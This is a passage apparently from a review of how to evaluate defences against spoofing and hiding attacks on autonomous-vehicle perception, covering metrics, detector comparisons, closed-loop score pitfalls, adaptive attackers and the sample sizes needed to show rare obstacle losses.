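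| Real obstacles lost | Separate rates for pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and small objects, at each range of distances |
| Delay | Time from the first measurement to the planner's response, including the slowest cases |
| Unnecessary stops | Number per hour or kilometre, and how hard the vehicle braked |
| Collisions | Separate counts for hitting an obstacle and being hit from behind |
| Adaptive attacks | Results against an attacker who knows the defence and its settings |

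Tests need to cover both kinds of attack because a detector that does well against one can do badly against the other. Zhang, Panse and colleagues ranked nine detectors by how well they resisted false vehicles and by how well they found hidden ones, and the two rankings were nearly opposite (*R*² = 0.87). In one set of tests, CenterPoint, which uses a single scan, reported 32% of false vehicles and missed 77% of hidden ones, while PTT, which uses 32 scans, reported 50% and missed 50%.

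A single score from a closed-loop test can hide the same difference. In *AD2* (2026), attacks on camera images, including one that added false objects, lowered the driving scores of two simulated systems by up to 99%. Such scores usually combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. A vehicle that stops permanently can therefore score as badly as one that crashes, although the two failures call for different defences.

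In these tests, an adaptive attacker should try to get a false obstacle past the defence and also try to make the defence delete a real obstacle, as happened in the attack on CARLO. Researchers usually test the first. Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard for both, but most of the defences have not been tested this way.

Showing that losses are rare also takes a lot of data. If a defence loses none of *n* independent real obstacles, the true loss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that it loses fewer than one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 obstacles with no losses. Ten scans of the same parked car don't count as ten independent obstacles, because a filter that keeps the car in one scan will probably keep it in the next.
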